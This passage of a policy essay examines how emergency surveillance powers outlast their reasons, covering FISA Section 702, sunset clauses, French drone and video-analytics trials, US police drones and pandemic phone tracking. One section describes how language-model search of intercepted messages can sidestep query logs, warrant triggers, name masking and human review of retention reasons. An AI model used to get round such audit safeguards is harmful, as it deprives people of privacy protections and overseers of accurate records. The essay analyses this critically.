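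Klein (2026), who chaired the board when it wrote its 2020 report, told the Senate that there had been no documented case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades, and described the improper searches as unintentional. The surveillance court, however, called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". Agents may have misunderstood the rules, but they chose to search for political donors and people arrested at protests.

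Reform has probably helped. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the previous year's 5,518, though officials said it had "slightly increased".

### What still runs after the lapse of June 2026

Congress had renewed Section 702 each time it was due to expire, but in April 2026 it passed only a short extension. President Donald Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The House voted down a further extension on 11 June, and the section lapsed the next day for the first time since it was enacted in 2008.

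The surveillance continues anyway, because the court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March and the 2008 act lets existing orders run until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply with the government's demands. The court can punish a company that refuses, and companies that obey keep their protection from lawsuits. When the Protect America Act expired in 2008, the court likewise held that a company still had to obey instructions issued before the expiry.

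News From The States reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, who wanted the section renewed, had warned of litigation and a possible halt to collection. So far the programme seems to have continued without interruption. The legislators who allowed the lapse have therefore gained several months to argue about reform, with little visible loss of intelligence.

Unless Congress acts, that will change on 17 March 2027. The government will then generally need a separate court order for each target under the older part of FISA, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Officials could not prepare applications for all 349,823 targets they reported for 2025, and many of those targets would not meet the test.

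Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, allows bulk surveillance abroad without permission from Congress or a court. Before the lapse, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton, the intelligence committee's chair, also urged the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap that Section 702 would leave. If that order covered collection inside the United States, the programme would again rest on presidential authority alone, as it did in 2001. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* urged Congress to ask whether the administration thinks the president already has this power.

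Congress is considering three kinds of bill. One would simply extend Section 702. Another would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans, and would narrow the range of companies that must help. The third, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would require a warrant except in emergencies and make wider reforms. Opponents of a warrant rule point out, for example in a Lawfare commentary, that a search collects no new data and can identify Americans whom foreign hackers are targeting. A federal district court in New York held that the constitution requires a warrant for these searches, while the surveillance court has repeatedly found them reasonable without one.

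Supporters of renewal are in a hurry because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, favours renewal but expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Some Republicans want to attach the extension to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected to that plan on 12 November. Negotiators had not reached a decision on it by 18 November, and Congress had still not restored Section 702 in early December.

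### Searching intercepted messages with a language model

The rules for Section 702 assume that an analyst types a search term, such as a name or an email address. Software then finds messages containing the term, and a log records who searched for what. Auditors can read the log, and the FBI's published figures come from counting such searches.

A language model can search stored messages by meaning. It converts each message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts an analyst's question in the same way and retrieves the messages whose lists are closest. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of an analyst who asks who is organising a protest. The model may find a person who never used the word "protest" and whose name the analyst never typed.

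If a warrant is necessary only when someone enters an American's name, an analyst could reach the same messages without one by asking a general question. The official count of searches could also fall while officials read more of Americans' correspondence.

Two other safeguards weaken in a similar way. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an official who wants the name must ask for it and give a reason. A model that compares several reports may work out the name without anyone asking for it. Agencies must normally delete Americans' messages after five years unless an official records an intelligence reason to keep them. A model can draft thousands of these reasons a day, far more than an official can properly check. These changes are a "safeguard rollback" in Naarttijärvi's sense.

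The surveillance court has begun to distinguish automated processing of messages from showing or acting on the results. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes two of its decisions. In 2023 the court let the NSA's computers sort and label messages automatically, provided they did not show the results to anyone or act on them. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that processes messages on arrival but returns them only after an analyst submits a search. The published opinions do not reveal the technology, so the article's comparison of these tools to search engines with language models is an inference, though a sensible one.

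Under the article's interpretation, a person must start every search and give a factual reason beforehand, and present AI systems probably cannot meet that requirement. The claim about AI systems already looks weak, because an AI agent can write a plausible reason before it searches a database. The obstacle is the court's requirement that the analyst be human. Even that rule does not solve the protest example, since a human asks the question.

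The court seems aware of the problem. The American Prospect reported that in March 2026 the court renewed the programme but objected to filtering tools that agencies use to sift messages for people in contact with foreign targets. The ruling is still secret.

Automation could also protect privacy if it spares analysts from reading irrelevant messages. That depends on accuracy, and models sometimes generate false information or give different answers to the same question. An analyst can check a tool's answer if the tool shows the original messages. A prediction that someone will become dangerous can't be checked this way, because if nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong. The public does not know how much agencies use language models on these collections. Restore The Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* quotes a report that Anthropic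 was willing to let the NSA use its model Claude on material collected under FISA.

### Jackson's warning

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had defied a wartime military order removing people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that a military order is unlikely to outlast the emergency, but that a court that finds it constitutional turns it into a principle. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can claim an urgent need.

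The history of the phone records programme supports Jackson's view of what judges' approval can do. In 2004 the court accepted that a whole mass of internet records could be relevant because a few of them were. Government lawyers used the same argument in 2006 to seek phone records under a different statute. No attack or other new emergency prompted that extension, and the orders continued for nine years.

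Jackson's assumption about unapproved orders fits less well. Bush's authorisations lasted more than five years without court approval for most of the programme, and they might have continued if a newspaper had not exposed them. Terrorism does not end with an armistice, so officials can always say that the emergency continues. Judicial approval did not make the phone programme permanent either, since an appeals court rejected its legal basis and Congress ended it. The surveillance court's orders also brought limits and reports that Stellar Wind had lacked. Jackson was right about the danger of approval, but secrecy made it worse here, because for seven years the public did not know about the court's reading of the law and so could not challenge it.

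### Gross's proposal to break the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross suggested another way to keep emergency measures out of ordinary law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argued that officials facing a grave danger may sometimes have to act illegally. They should then openly admit what they did and let the public decide whether to ratify it. Legislators might protect them from lawsuits, a jury might acquit them, or the public might refuse to ratify their actions and leave them to face punishment. The risk of punishment should deter officials from breaking the law too readily, and the law would stay unchanged.

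Stellar Wind failed Gross's test from the start. Bush kept it secret, and after the 2005 leak he admitted to only part of it, which he insisted was lawful. Officials could hardly have published their targets, but they could have told the public that they were collecting Americans' call records. Terrorists would have learned something from that, though perhaps not much, because they already had reason to assume that someone was monitoring their calls.

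Gross wanted ratification to excuse a particular act without changing the rule. Congress came closest to this in 2008, when it protected the telephone companies from liability for their past conduct. That protection did not by itself permit anything new, but the same statute also created Section 702, a general power for the future. Nothing in Gross's proposal can force legislators to stop at excusing what has already happened.

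Ratification also requires people to know what they are approving. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, and the government later argued that the renewals showed support for the telephone programme. The oversight board rejected this argument because the public could not have known about the secret interpretation of the law, and many legislators may not have known either. After Snowden's leaks made an open debate possible, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records within two years but kept Section 702.

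## Temporary permissions that are renewed: sunset clauses, trials and waivers

Congress set expiry dates for both Section 215 and Section 702, then repeatedly postponed them. Legislators often accept an unusual power more readily if it is temporary. Three common forms of temporary permission are sunset clauses, trials and waivers.

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. In principle this puts the burden on those who want to keep the power, because they have to win a vote. But renewal suits the agencies that use the power and the ministers who would be blamed if something went wrong after it lapsed.

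A trial also has an end date, but evaluators are supposed to report before then on how well the new method works. Legislators then end the trial, extend it or make the method permanent. Companies that supplied the equipment gain from an extension because it keeps them in a market that may grow.

A waiver lets a named user depart from a rule that still binds everyone else. It should end when its term runs out, when the holder breaks its conditions or when the regulator changes the rule. Renewing it benefits the holder and lets the regulator put off the harder job of writing a rule for everybody.

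### France's state of emergency

On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law, which let officials place people under house arrest and order searches of homes without a judge's permission. The government could keep these powers for only 12 days without a vote in parliament.

Parliament extended the emergency six times over two years (Bourekba, 2020, *COVID-19 and terrorism*). It came closest to ending in July 2016, just after a parliamentary inquiry reported that the effect of the measures had faded quickly. On 14 July Hollande announced that they would lapse on the 26th. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week parliament voted to extend the emergency for another six months. The vote can hardly have been a judgement on how well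 the powers worked, since they were in force when the attack took place.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a new law had just moved milder versions of four of its powers into ordinary law. Officials could now confine a suspect to a town instead of a home, close places of worship, and set up security zones around events. Police could carry out searches, but only with a judge's approval. Bourekba treats this as an exception becoming normal practice, which is right about how long the powers lasted, though requiring a judge's approval was a real improvement.

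The four powers had their own sunset clause, under which they would expire at the end of 2020. Parliament postponed the expiry by seven months and then abolished the clause in July 2021.

### Do sunset clauses make legislators look again?

Britain renewed temporary powers for much longer. In November 1974 bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people, and within days Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in a single sitting. The home secretary who introduced it called its powers "draconian". Deaths in the Northern Ireland conflict had dropped sharply by 1977, but temporary powers of this kind stayed in force until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

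In *The Normalisation of Emergency Powers*, Ní Cheallacháin examined 85 House of Commons debates on counterterrorism between 1973 and 2019. The main debate on the 1974 bill lasted six hours and included 42 speeches. Debates on renewing it averaged 13 speeches and took no more than two hours. Of the 667 MPs who spoke, half spoke in only one debate, usually just after an attack, and about a fifth spoke in four or more.

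A short debate can still be careful, because MPs have less to say about a law they already know. The arguments they used reveal more than the length of the debates. When violence fell, supporters of the act said it was working and should continue, while opponents said it had done its job and could go. MPs had never agreed whether the powers were meant to end political violence, reduce it or simply condemn it, so they could not use figures on violence to settle whether to keep the act.

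Scrutiny also helped to entrench the powers. Most MPs accepted renewal and concentrated on improving reviews and appeals, which made the act look more like ordinary law. In an official review in 1983, Lord Jellicoe concluded that it made "little sense" to have special powers only against terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. He recommended extending them to international terrorism, more for consistency than because of any new danger. Ní Cheallacháin does, however, credit Parliament with preventing additional powers.

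The Australian evidence is similar. In 2005 the federal parliament introduced preventative detention and control orders, which restrict people whom no court has convicted. Both powers had a ten-year sunset clause. In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), the legal scholars Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams found that such clauses had mostly failed to produce serious reconsideration. Australia held reviews in the meantime, and its independent monitor of security law recommended repealing preventative detention and most uses of control orders. Parliament did not have to follow this advice, and in 2014, more than a year before the deadline, it extended both powers. It has extended them again since.

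A sunset clause can end temporary powers, as one did in Canada. In February 2007 its House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing two powers from a 2001 anti-terrorism law, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning. The government had no majority, so the opposition parties could outvote it. Parliament had to pass a new law to bring both powers back in 2013.

Legislators usually find it easier to renew a power than to let it lapse. Renewing a useless power does them little harm, since few voters will notice, but if they let it lapse they may be blamed after the next attack, even if the power could not have prevented it. The British MP Tom King said the criticism of a government in that position would be "ferocious". The people harmed by renewal are often few or unpopular, and if the power is secret they may not know that it affected them. Meanwhile, the agency can send witnesses who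 use the power every day.

### Drones over the French lockdown

From 18 March 2020, Paris police used drones they already owned to look for people breaking the lockdown, although no law or regulation provided for this. Two civil liberties groups went to court, and on 18 May the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the flights to stop. The police said they filmed from too high up to recognise anyone, but the court held that the drones could fly lower and zoom in, so they could collect personal data and needed a proper legal basis.

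The police then added software to blur people's images and flew the drones over demonstrations. In December the court stopped that as well. Parliament tried to authorise police drones in a wider security law, but in *Décision n° 2021-817 DC* (2021) the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, struck out the main drone provisions for lack of safeguards. A second law authorised the drones in January 2022. In June 2024 the national human rights commission (CNCDH), in *Surveillance de l'espace public*, described the use of camera drones since their legalisation as "massive".

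The court orders grounded the drones only temporarily, but they led to stronger safeguards. Under the 2022 law, a prefect, the state's local representative, must approve each operation for a stated purpose, place and period. The Constitutional Council also removed a clause that would have let police fly drones for four hours in an emergency without this approval.

In July 2026, Parliament adopted a security bill that again provided for emergencies. The text published by the Sénat, the upper house, lets an official approve an urgent drone flight "by any means", such as a phone call, with immediate effect. Formal approval must follow within an hour or the drone has to stop, and the approval can last at most 72 hours. This is stricter than the 2022 clause because someone outside the patrol still has to agree first. It is also stricter than the emergency clause in the European Union's AI Act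 that sometimes lets police start using a high-risk system and request authorisation afterwards.

### The Olympic video trial

The 2024 Paris Olympics gave the French government a temporary reason to put existing security cameras to a new use, although the Games were not a crisis and officials had years to prepare for them. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse live video at large sporting, recreational and cultural events and to alert an operator when it detected one of eight kinds of incident. The law excluded facial recognition, and a person had to decide what to do about each alert. There was an obvious case for such help, since the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

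An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, whom the interior minister had appointed, reported in January 2025. In Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the technical results vary widely with the type of incident:

- **Generally satisfactory:** people or vehicles in a forbidden area, movement in the wrong direction, and overcrowding.
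- **Still uncertain:** sudden crowd movements.
- **Uneven:** abandoned objects and firearms.
- **Very unsatisfactory:** fires, and people lying on the ground after a fall.

The committee called the software's practical value "limited but real". Its alerts led to only a handful of interventions, and it was most useful for spotting intrusions and wrong-way movement. It added little where many police were already present, so it was less useful during the Games than one might expect. The committee also found that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties, though the public had received too little information.

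These findings rest on a short period and mainly on the product of one company, Wintics. Missed detections were also hard to count, because an operator can check a false alarm, but no one records a weapon that both the software and the staff fail to notice. The Paris police, the two transport operators and the city of Cannes still praised the trial, according to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*.

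The committee left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent. A review by the Sénat concluded that the results were too weak to justify either making the trial permanent or abandoning it, and recommended an extension. It praised the trial as a genuine experiment, which it considered rare in French lawmaking. That praise is fair, since the evaluators published unflattering results before the trial expired. But if inconclusive results justify an extension, a trial can continue for as long as its results remain inconclusive. A sunset clause is supposed to end a power unless its supporters can show that it is worth keeping.

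The senators also wanted to try the software for longer periods and away from big events, because short events with heavy policing had limited what anyone could learn. This makes sense as research design but is politically odd, because an exceptional event had justified the power, and its modest usefulness there became a reason to use it in ordinary places.

### An end date that moved from 2025 to 2030

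The end date changed repeatedly, both before and after the Games:

| Step | End date of the trial |
|---|---|
| Bill before the lower house's law committee, 2023 | 30 June 2025 |
| Committee amendment, 2023 | 31 December 2024 |
| Law of 19 May 2023 | 31 March 2025 |
| Amendment to a transport security bill, struck down in April 2025 | 31 December 2027 |
| Law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics | 31 December 2027 |
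| Security law adopted in July 2026 | 31 December 2030 |

*Amendement n° CL400*, by Rudigoz, Gouffier Valente and colleagues, had the earliest date in the table and would have ended the trial less than four months after the Paralympics. The committee adopted the amendment, but the final law let the trial run three months longer.

The first attempt to extend the trial shows how little a renewal can involve. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)*, the government only changed the end date and postponed the next evaluation to match. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension on 24 April 2025 because it was unrelated to the transport bill, according to a court submission by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The objection was procedural, but the trial had by then expired, and it had no legal basis for almost a year.

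The law of March 2026 revived it, with the 2030 Winter Games as the stated reason, but set an end date more than two years before the Games begin. The rapporteur for the bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, had pointed out the mismatch. *Amendement n° CL44* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed allowing the software only from 1 to 17 February 2030, the days of the Games. The committee rejected the amendment, the only version in which the period matched the stated reason.

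Four months later parliament extended the trial again, to the end of 2030, in a wide-ranging security law called RIPOST. Police can have gained very little new experience in those four months. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported on 14 August that the Constitutional Council had upheld most of the law.

It also widened the trial by letting police use the software in and around public buildings and other places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. The interior minister draws up the list of these places. Under the bill parliament adopted, permission to use the software at places at permanent risk could last as long as permission for the cameras themselves. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), written after the constitutional review, describes permissions of up to three months that officials can renew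 indefinitely. The group expects near-permanent surveillance and calls the process a strategy of small steps. Its prediction is reasonable because, although officials must suspend a permission once its conditions no longer hold, they seldom declare a terrorist threat over.

Supporters have tried to extend the same model to shops. The Assemblée nationale passed a bill for a trial of software that detects possible theft, also to run until the end of 2027. A report to the chamber described the idea as a continuation of the Olympic trials. The bill then stalled. In 2026 the deputy Paul Midy tried to add its contents to the RIPOST law, but negotiators from the two houses removed them. According to La Quadrature du Net, many shops already use such software, although the privacy regulator considers it illegal.

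### American police drones and the rule on keeping them in sight

Since 2016, the basic US rule for small commercial drones has required the pilot, or a chain of observers, to keep the aircraft in sight throughout the flight so that it does not hit a helicopter or fall on someone. Anyone who wants to fly farther needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Beyond Line of Sight*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the rule suits simple flights but becomes a serious obstacle in disasters, when damage may stretch for dozens of miles.

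The FAA has a fast emergency procedure through which a fire service or police force can request permission for a particular urgent drone operation and may have an answer within hours. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the agency approved dozens of operations for rescue and inspection. Such a permission ends with the operation, whereas a standing waiver lasts for years and covers flights that nobody has yet planned.

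Police in Chula Vista, California, used case-by-case permission to build a routine drone service. They began sending drones to emergency calls in October 2018 under a federal pilot programme. When a call comes in, a drone takes off from a rooftop and a pilot at police headquarters steers it to the address, often before patrol cars arrive. Officers on the way can watch the video and see, for example, whether a reported gun is really a cigarette lighter. The FAA gradually widened the permission until the drones could reach most of the city, and other police forces copied the model, known as "drone as first responder".

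For years each new police force had to make its own case to the FAA, which could take many months. In 2025 the agency simplified the application and began to approve some within days. By that autumn it had granted about 1,400 waivers for these programmes since 2018, roughly 410 of them in the few months since the change, according to figures cited by EFF. With that many waivers in force, the rule had become a formality for police before the FAA had replaced it.

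The police case for the drones is speed. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that a pilot programme in Oceanside, also in southern California, halved response times for the most urgent calls, and that the force is adding two drones. Halving response times is a large gain, but a drone with a camera cannot stop a fight or treat a wound. Assessing what the programme achieved for callers would also require data on how much sooner officers arrived and how often the video changed what they did.

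The general rule has taken longer than planned. Drone Industry Review's *BVLOS Final Push* (2025) reports that a presidential order in June 2025 required a final version within 240 days. That made it due around 1 February 2026. The FAA published a proposal in summer 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that it covers public safety as well as deliveries and farming, and would keep drones below 400 feet and require them to take off from approved sites with controlled access. In January 2026 AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) reported that the rule might be final by the end of March. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) explains that the FAA sent it to the White House on 10 July for review, one of the last steps before publication. Its contents were still secret.

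### What a safety record can prove

The history of the drone rule can be read as a success. In 2016 nobody had good evidence about long-distance drone flights over American cities, so allowing them generally would have been reckless, and banning them completely would have prevented anyone from gathering that evidence. Waivers let a few users fly under conditions, report problems and build a record. The regulator could withdraw permission from one police force without grounding the rest. On this view, the waivers were meant to lead to a permanent rule, and their renewal is no cause for suspicion.

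Suppose that a police force completes 10,000 flights without a serious accident. If the true risk per flight is *p* and flights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The record therefore makes a risk above roughly 1 in 3,300 flights unlikely, but it cannot rule out a lower one. If police across the country made a million flights a year, a risk just under that limit would still mean about 300 serious accidents a year. A regulator needs to pool the records of many users before it extends the permission to everyone, and should allow for the possibility that the first applicants are unusually careful or fly in unusually good weather.

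A good record is also evidence only about what the regulator assessed. The FAA assesses whether a drone might hit something, not whether police should film back gardens on the way to a call. In 2024 the magazine *WIRED* analysed more than 10,000 of Chula Vista's flights and found that about one in ten had no clearly stated purpose and no link to a relevant emergency call. Those flights may have been safe, in which case they would count in favour of a wider aviation rule.

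### Learning or drift

Extending a permission counts as learning if findings from the first period change what happens in the next. That requires someone to write down beforehand what the permission is for and which result would end it. The British MPs who drew opposite conclusions from the same fall in violence had not agreed on these terms. France did better with its video trial, because independent evaluators measured each type of incident separately and published the results in time for the vote.

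The legislators' response to the results is less encouraging. The longer permissions of 2026 do address the finding that events were too short for a proper test. But the law does not require the functions that performed worst to be dropped, and it leaves the choice of incidents to the government. It also added new kinds of places before anyone had shown that the software worked well in the old ones. Widening a trial while extending it makes the next evaluation harder, because a better result might come from improved software or from easier locations.

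Drift is easiest to recognise when the reason for a permission changes but the permission remains. The French software was permitted for the 2024 Games, then for the 2030 Games, and now also for places with no games. The new reason may be good, but it should receive as much scrutiny as a new power would. A legislature could ensure this by letting the old permission expire and requiring a new bill for the new purpose, as Canada's parliament in effect did between 2007 and 2013.

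The law could set a more precise rule for software trials by renewing each function separately and requiring a minimum result for each. France might then have kept intruder detection after March 2025, while fire and fall detection would have ended unless the supplier could show in a new test that it worked.

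## Data collected in one emergency and used for other ends: pandemic tracking

Letting a permission expire does not delete the records that officials collected under it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments gathered detailed records of where people had been and whom they had met, and police soon wanted some of them for criminal cases. In Israel, officials did the reverse, tracing infections with records meant for catching terrorists.

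### Israel's secret database

The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, has a database known as "the Tool". *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021) reports that by 2021 phone companies had been sending it records of all Israeli communications for nearly two decades. The records include phones' locations but not the content of conversations. The law that allowed the collection was public, but most Israelis learned of the database only in 2020, when a newspaper exposed it.

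Like the Paris police with their lockdown drones, the Shin Bet already had the equipment and used it before anyone had authorised the new purpose. It began tracing infected people around 8 March 2020, and the government issued emergency regulations about a week later. Tracing worked as follows:

1. The health ministry sent the Shin Bet an infected person's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis.
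2. The agency reconstructed the phone's movements over the previous 14 days.
3. It looked for other phones that had been within two metres for at least 15 minutes.
4. It gave the ministry the names and phone numbers of their owners, with the time and place of each contact.
5. The ministry sent those people a text message telling them to isolate for 14 days.

Nobody had to install anything or agree to take part, and the method worked even with the simplest mobile phones.

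### The courts ask for a statute

By the end of March the government had replaced the emergency regulations with a decision under section 7(b)(6) of the law on the Shin Bet. This clause lets ministers, with the consent of a parliamentary subcommittee, give the agency extra tasks that protect "essential national security interests". When members of the subcommittee asked how long the tracking would be necessary, the health ministry could not say. It added that tracing would matter even more once the lockdown eased, so an improvement in the epidemic would not have ended the need for tracking.

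In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, decided on 26 April 2020, the Supreme Court of Israel accepted that the clause could cover a severe and imminent danger to the public, even a medical one. But the court held that urgency justified acting without parliament only at first, and it required a temporary statute for the tracking to continue past the end of the month. It also let infected journalists refuse tracking to protect their sources.

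The government extended its decision while it considered a bill, then let the tracking lapse in June when infections fell. Infections rose again within weeks, and the Shin Bet resumed tracking on 1 July under a temporary law. Parliament passed the full statute on 20 July by 48 votes to 23. The statute allowed tracking for up to 21 days at a time, if ministers were convinced there was no suitable alternative, and required the health ministry to promote a voluntary app.

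The statute was to expire after six months, and its drafters had deliberately left out any power to extend it. But parliament dissolved in December because it had not passed a budget, and a constitutional rule then automatically extended expiring laws, so the statute ran for almost a year in total.

By early 2021 ministers had authorised the tracking 12 times in a row. The Supreme Court of Israel's *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021) found that they had never set measurable criteria for continuing or stopping it. The number of interviewers who traced contacts by telephone had tripled to about 3,000, and millions of people had been vaccinated, but the scope of the tracking had not changed. The privacy regulator had been calling for narrower use since October. The Shin Bet also wanted a narrower emergency power than ministers gave it, which does not fit the usual account of function creep. In December it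 proposed tracking everyone only when there were more than 4,000 new cases a day.

On 1 March 2021 six of the seven judges ruled that from 14 March the agency could track only patients who refused to cooperate with interviewers or reported no contacts. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021), only about 4,500 of 720,000 infected people (about 0.6%) had refused to cooperate between September 2020 and April 2021.

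### What the tracking achieved

The best figures come from another audit, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. By 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had identified 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719, or about 3.5 per cent, tested positive. The agency later reported a rate of 4.6 per cent. By contrast, about 24 per cent of the contacts whom patients named in interviews tested positive.

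Many of these contacts had probably never taken place, as the system could mistake people on different floors of a building for close contacts. The low percentage does not by itself prove that the tracking was wrong, because most people who meet an infected person do not catch the disease. But Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that about 40 per cent of the messages were found on examination to be unjustified. Figures given to parliament in February 2021 were similar. More than half of the recipients objected, and officials upheld about two-thirds of the objections. One of the judges wrote that such errors had put tens of thousands of people into unnecessary quarantine.

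The tracking identified 17,719 contacts who tested positive, equal to 28.5 per cent of all the patients whose details the ministry had sent to the agency. It was also faster than interviews, which could start several hours after a diagnosis, took up to 12 hours and relied on the patient's memory. But interviewers may have found many of the same people. The tracking's value depends on how many infected people the Shin Bet found whom nobody else would have, and the ministry kept changing how it presented this evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance* reported that the agency's involvement had dropped from 40–60 per cent of the time to 10 per cent by December 2020.

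Interviewing also worked better than the government implied. Interviewers completed at least 95 per cent of cases while there were no more than 3,000 new infections a day, and 89 per cent at the peak in January 2021. The voluntary app did badly. In one week in summer 2020, more people removed it (74,000) than downloaded it (71,600). The government took this as proof that it needed the Shin Bet. Critics thought that officials had little reason to improve the app because they had the Shin Bet, which is compatible with the government's view.

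### Five days of Omicron

The law expired in July 2021. In late November, after the first reports of the Omicron variant, the government issued new emergency regulations and the Shin Bet began tracking again. Cyprus Mail's *Israel's top court rejects petition against Omicron phone tracking* (2021) reported "at least two" confirmed Omicron cases in Israel. Under the previous law, the ministry could not request help unless there were more than 200 new cases a day. The new regulations had no such threshold, but they covered only people with confirmed or suspected Omicron and lasted five days.

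On 2 December 2021, Israel's Supreme Court upheld the measures for tracking the omicron variant because they were so brief and narrow. The government dropped them that evening (Ben Zion, 2021, *Israel halts controversial tech to track omicron variant*). Ministers presented this as a professional judgement, but Cahane thinks they probably did it because members of parliament from both sides opposed the bill that would have had to follow.

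By the time Omicron appeared, the improvisation of March 2020 had become an organisational precedent. Weeks earlier, the government had rehearsed its response to a fictional new variant, and the exercise included the Shin Bet's database. The second use still ended much sooner than the first, because this time continuing it required a vote that the government was likely to lose.

### Singapore changes its promise

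Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and promised that the data would serve only to contain the virus. On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether police could use it. The minister of state Desmond Tan replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for criminal investigations, including the app's (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). Police had already obtained TraceTogether data in a murder case. The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day as Tan's reply.

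Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had made the promise, said he "had not thought of" the code at the time, as Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* reports. His account is believable because the code was an ordinary law that applied to every kind of data, so nobody needed to extend it to the app. A promise about a new system is unreliable unless someone has checked which existing powers already apply to it.

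Four days later the government acknowledged its error, and on 2 February parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. These crimes include murder, rape and drug trafficking, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). The law also covered SafeEntry, the system people used to check in to shops and offices.

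The new law reduced the power the police had under the code, since they could no longer use the data to investigate, say, a burglary. But it still gave them a power that the original promise had ruled out. The promise is the fairer basis for comparison because people had relied on it when they installed the app, though the law at least made clear to them how the police could use their data.

### Check-ins in Western Australia

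Western Australians used an app called SafeWA to register at shops, bars and other venues, after being assured that only contact tracers would see the data. Police obtained it twice. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reports that police refused the state government's request to stop. The police commissioner held that officers may lawfully use any information unless a law expressly forbids it.

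The premier, Mark McGowan, publicly criticised the police. The Conversation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* argued that the government was responsible, because police are supposed to pursue any evidence they can legally get. That seems right, especially as the government had known about police access to the data since April 2021 and did not tell the public until mid-June. The government then rushed through a law restricting the data to contact tracing, without Singapore's exception for serious crime.

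The app had a public health use to protect. In its first year, it identified 2,500 contacts of infected people, including 80 per cent of the contacts in a four-day lockdown, according to Health Support Services' *SafeWA turns one* (2021).

Australia's federal government had passed such a law in May 2020, weeks after launching a separate app called COVIDSafe. The law made using the app's data for other purposes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so police could not make the argument that Western Australia's commissioner made a year later. But COVIDSafe was much less useful. In New South Wales, the most populous state, it found only 17 contacts whom interviewers had missed.

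### A pretended infection in Mainz

German police obtained data from Luca, a private company's check-in app, despite a clear legal ban. Thirteen German states had bought licences for the app. The infection protection law allowed the use of such records only for contact tracing and required their deletion after four weeks.

On 29 November 2021 a man fell after leaving a restaurant in Mainz and later died of his injuries. Police looking for witnesses asked the local health office for help. The office used Luca to request the guest list as if an infected person had been there, and the restaurant agreed to release it. Police then contacted 21 guests. When journalists uncovered this in January 2022, the prosecutors admitted that they had lacked a sufficient legal basis and apologised.

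Luca encrypted each check-in twice, so that nobody could read it unless both the venue and a health office unlocked it. This protected the data from thieves and from curious employees of the company, but not from a health office that gave a false reason for its request, because the venue had no way to tell an invented infection from a real one.

### Red codes for bank customers in Zhengzhou

Chinese cities gave each resident a health code on their phone. A green code let the holder use trains and enter buildings, while a red code meant quarantine. In June 2022, people from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to demand their savings from rural banks that had frozen withdrawals. Many found on arrival that their codes had turned red, although they had no known link to an infection.

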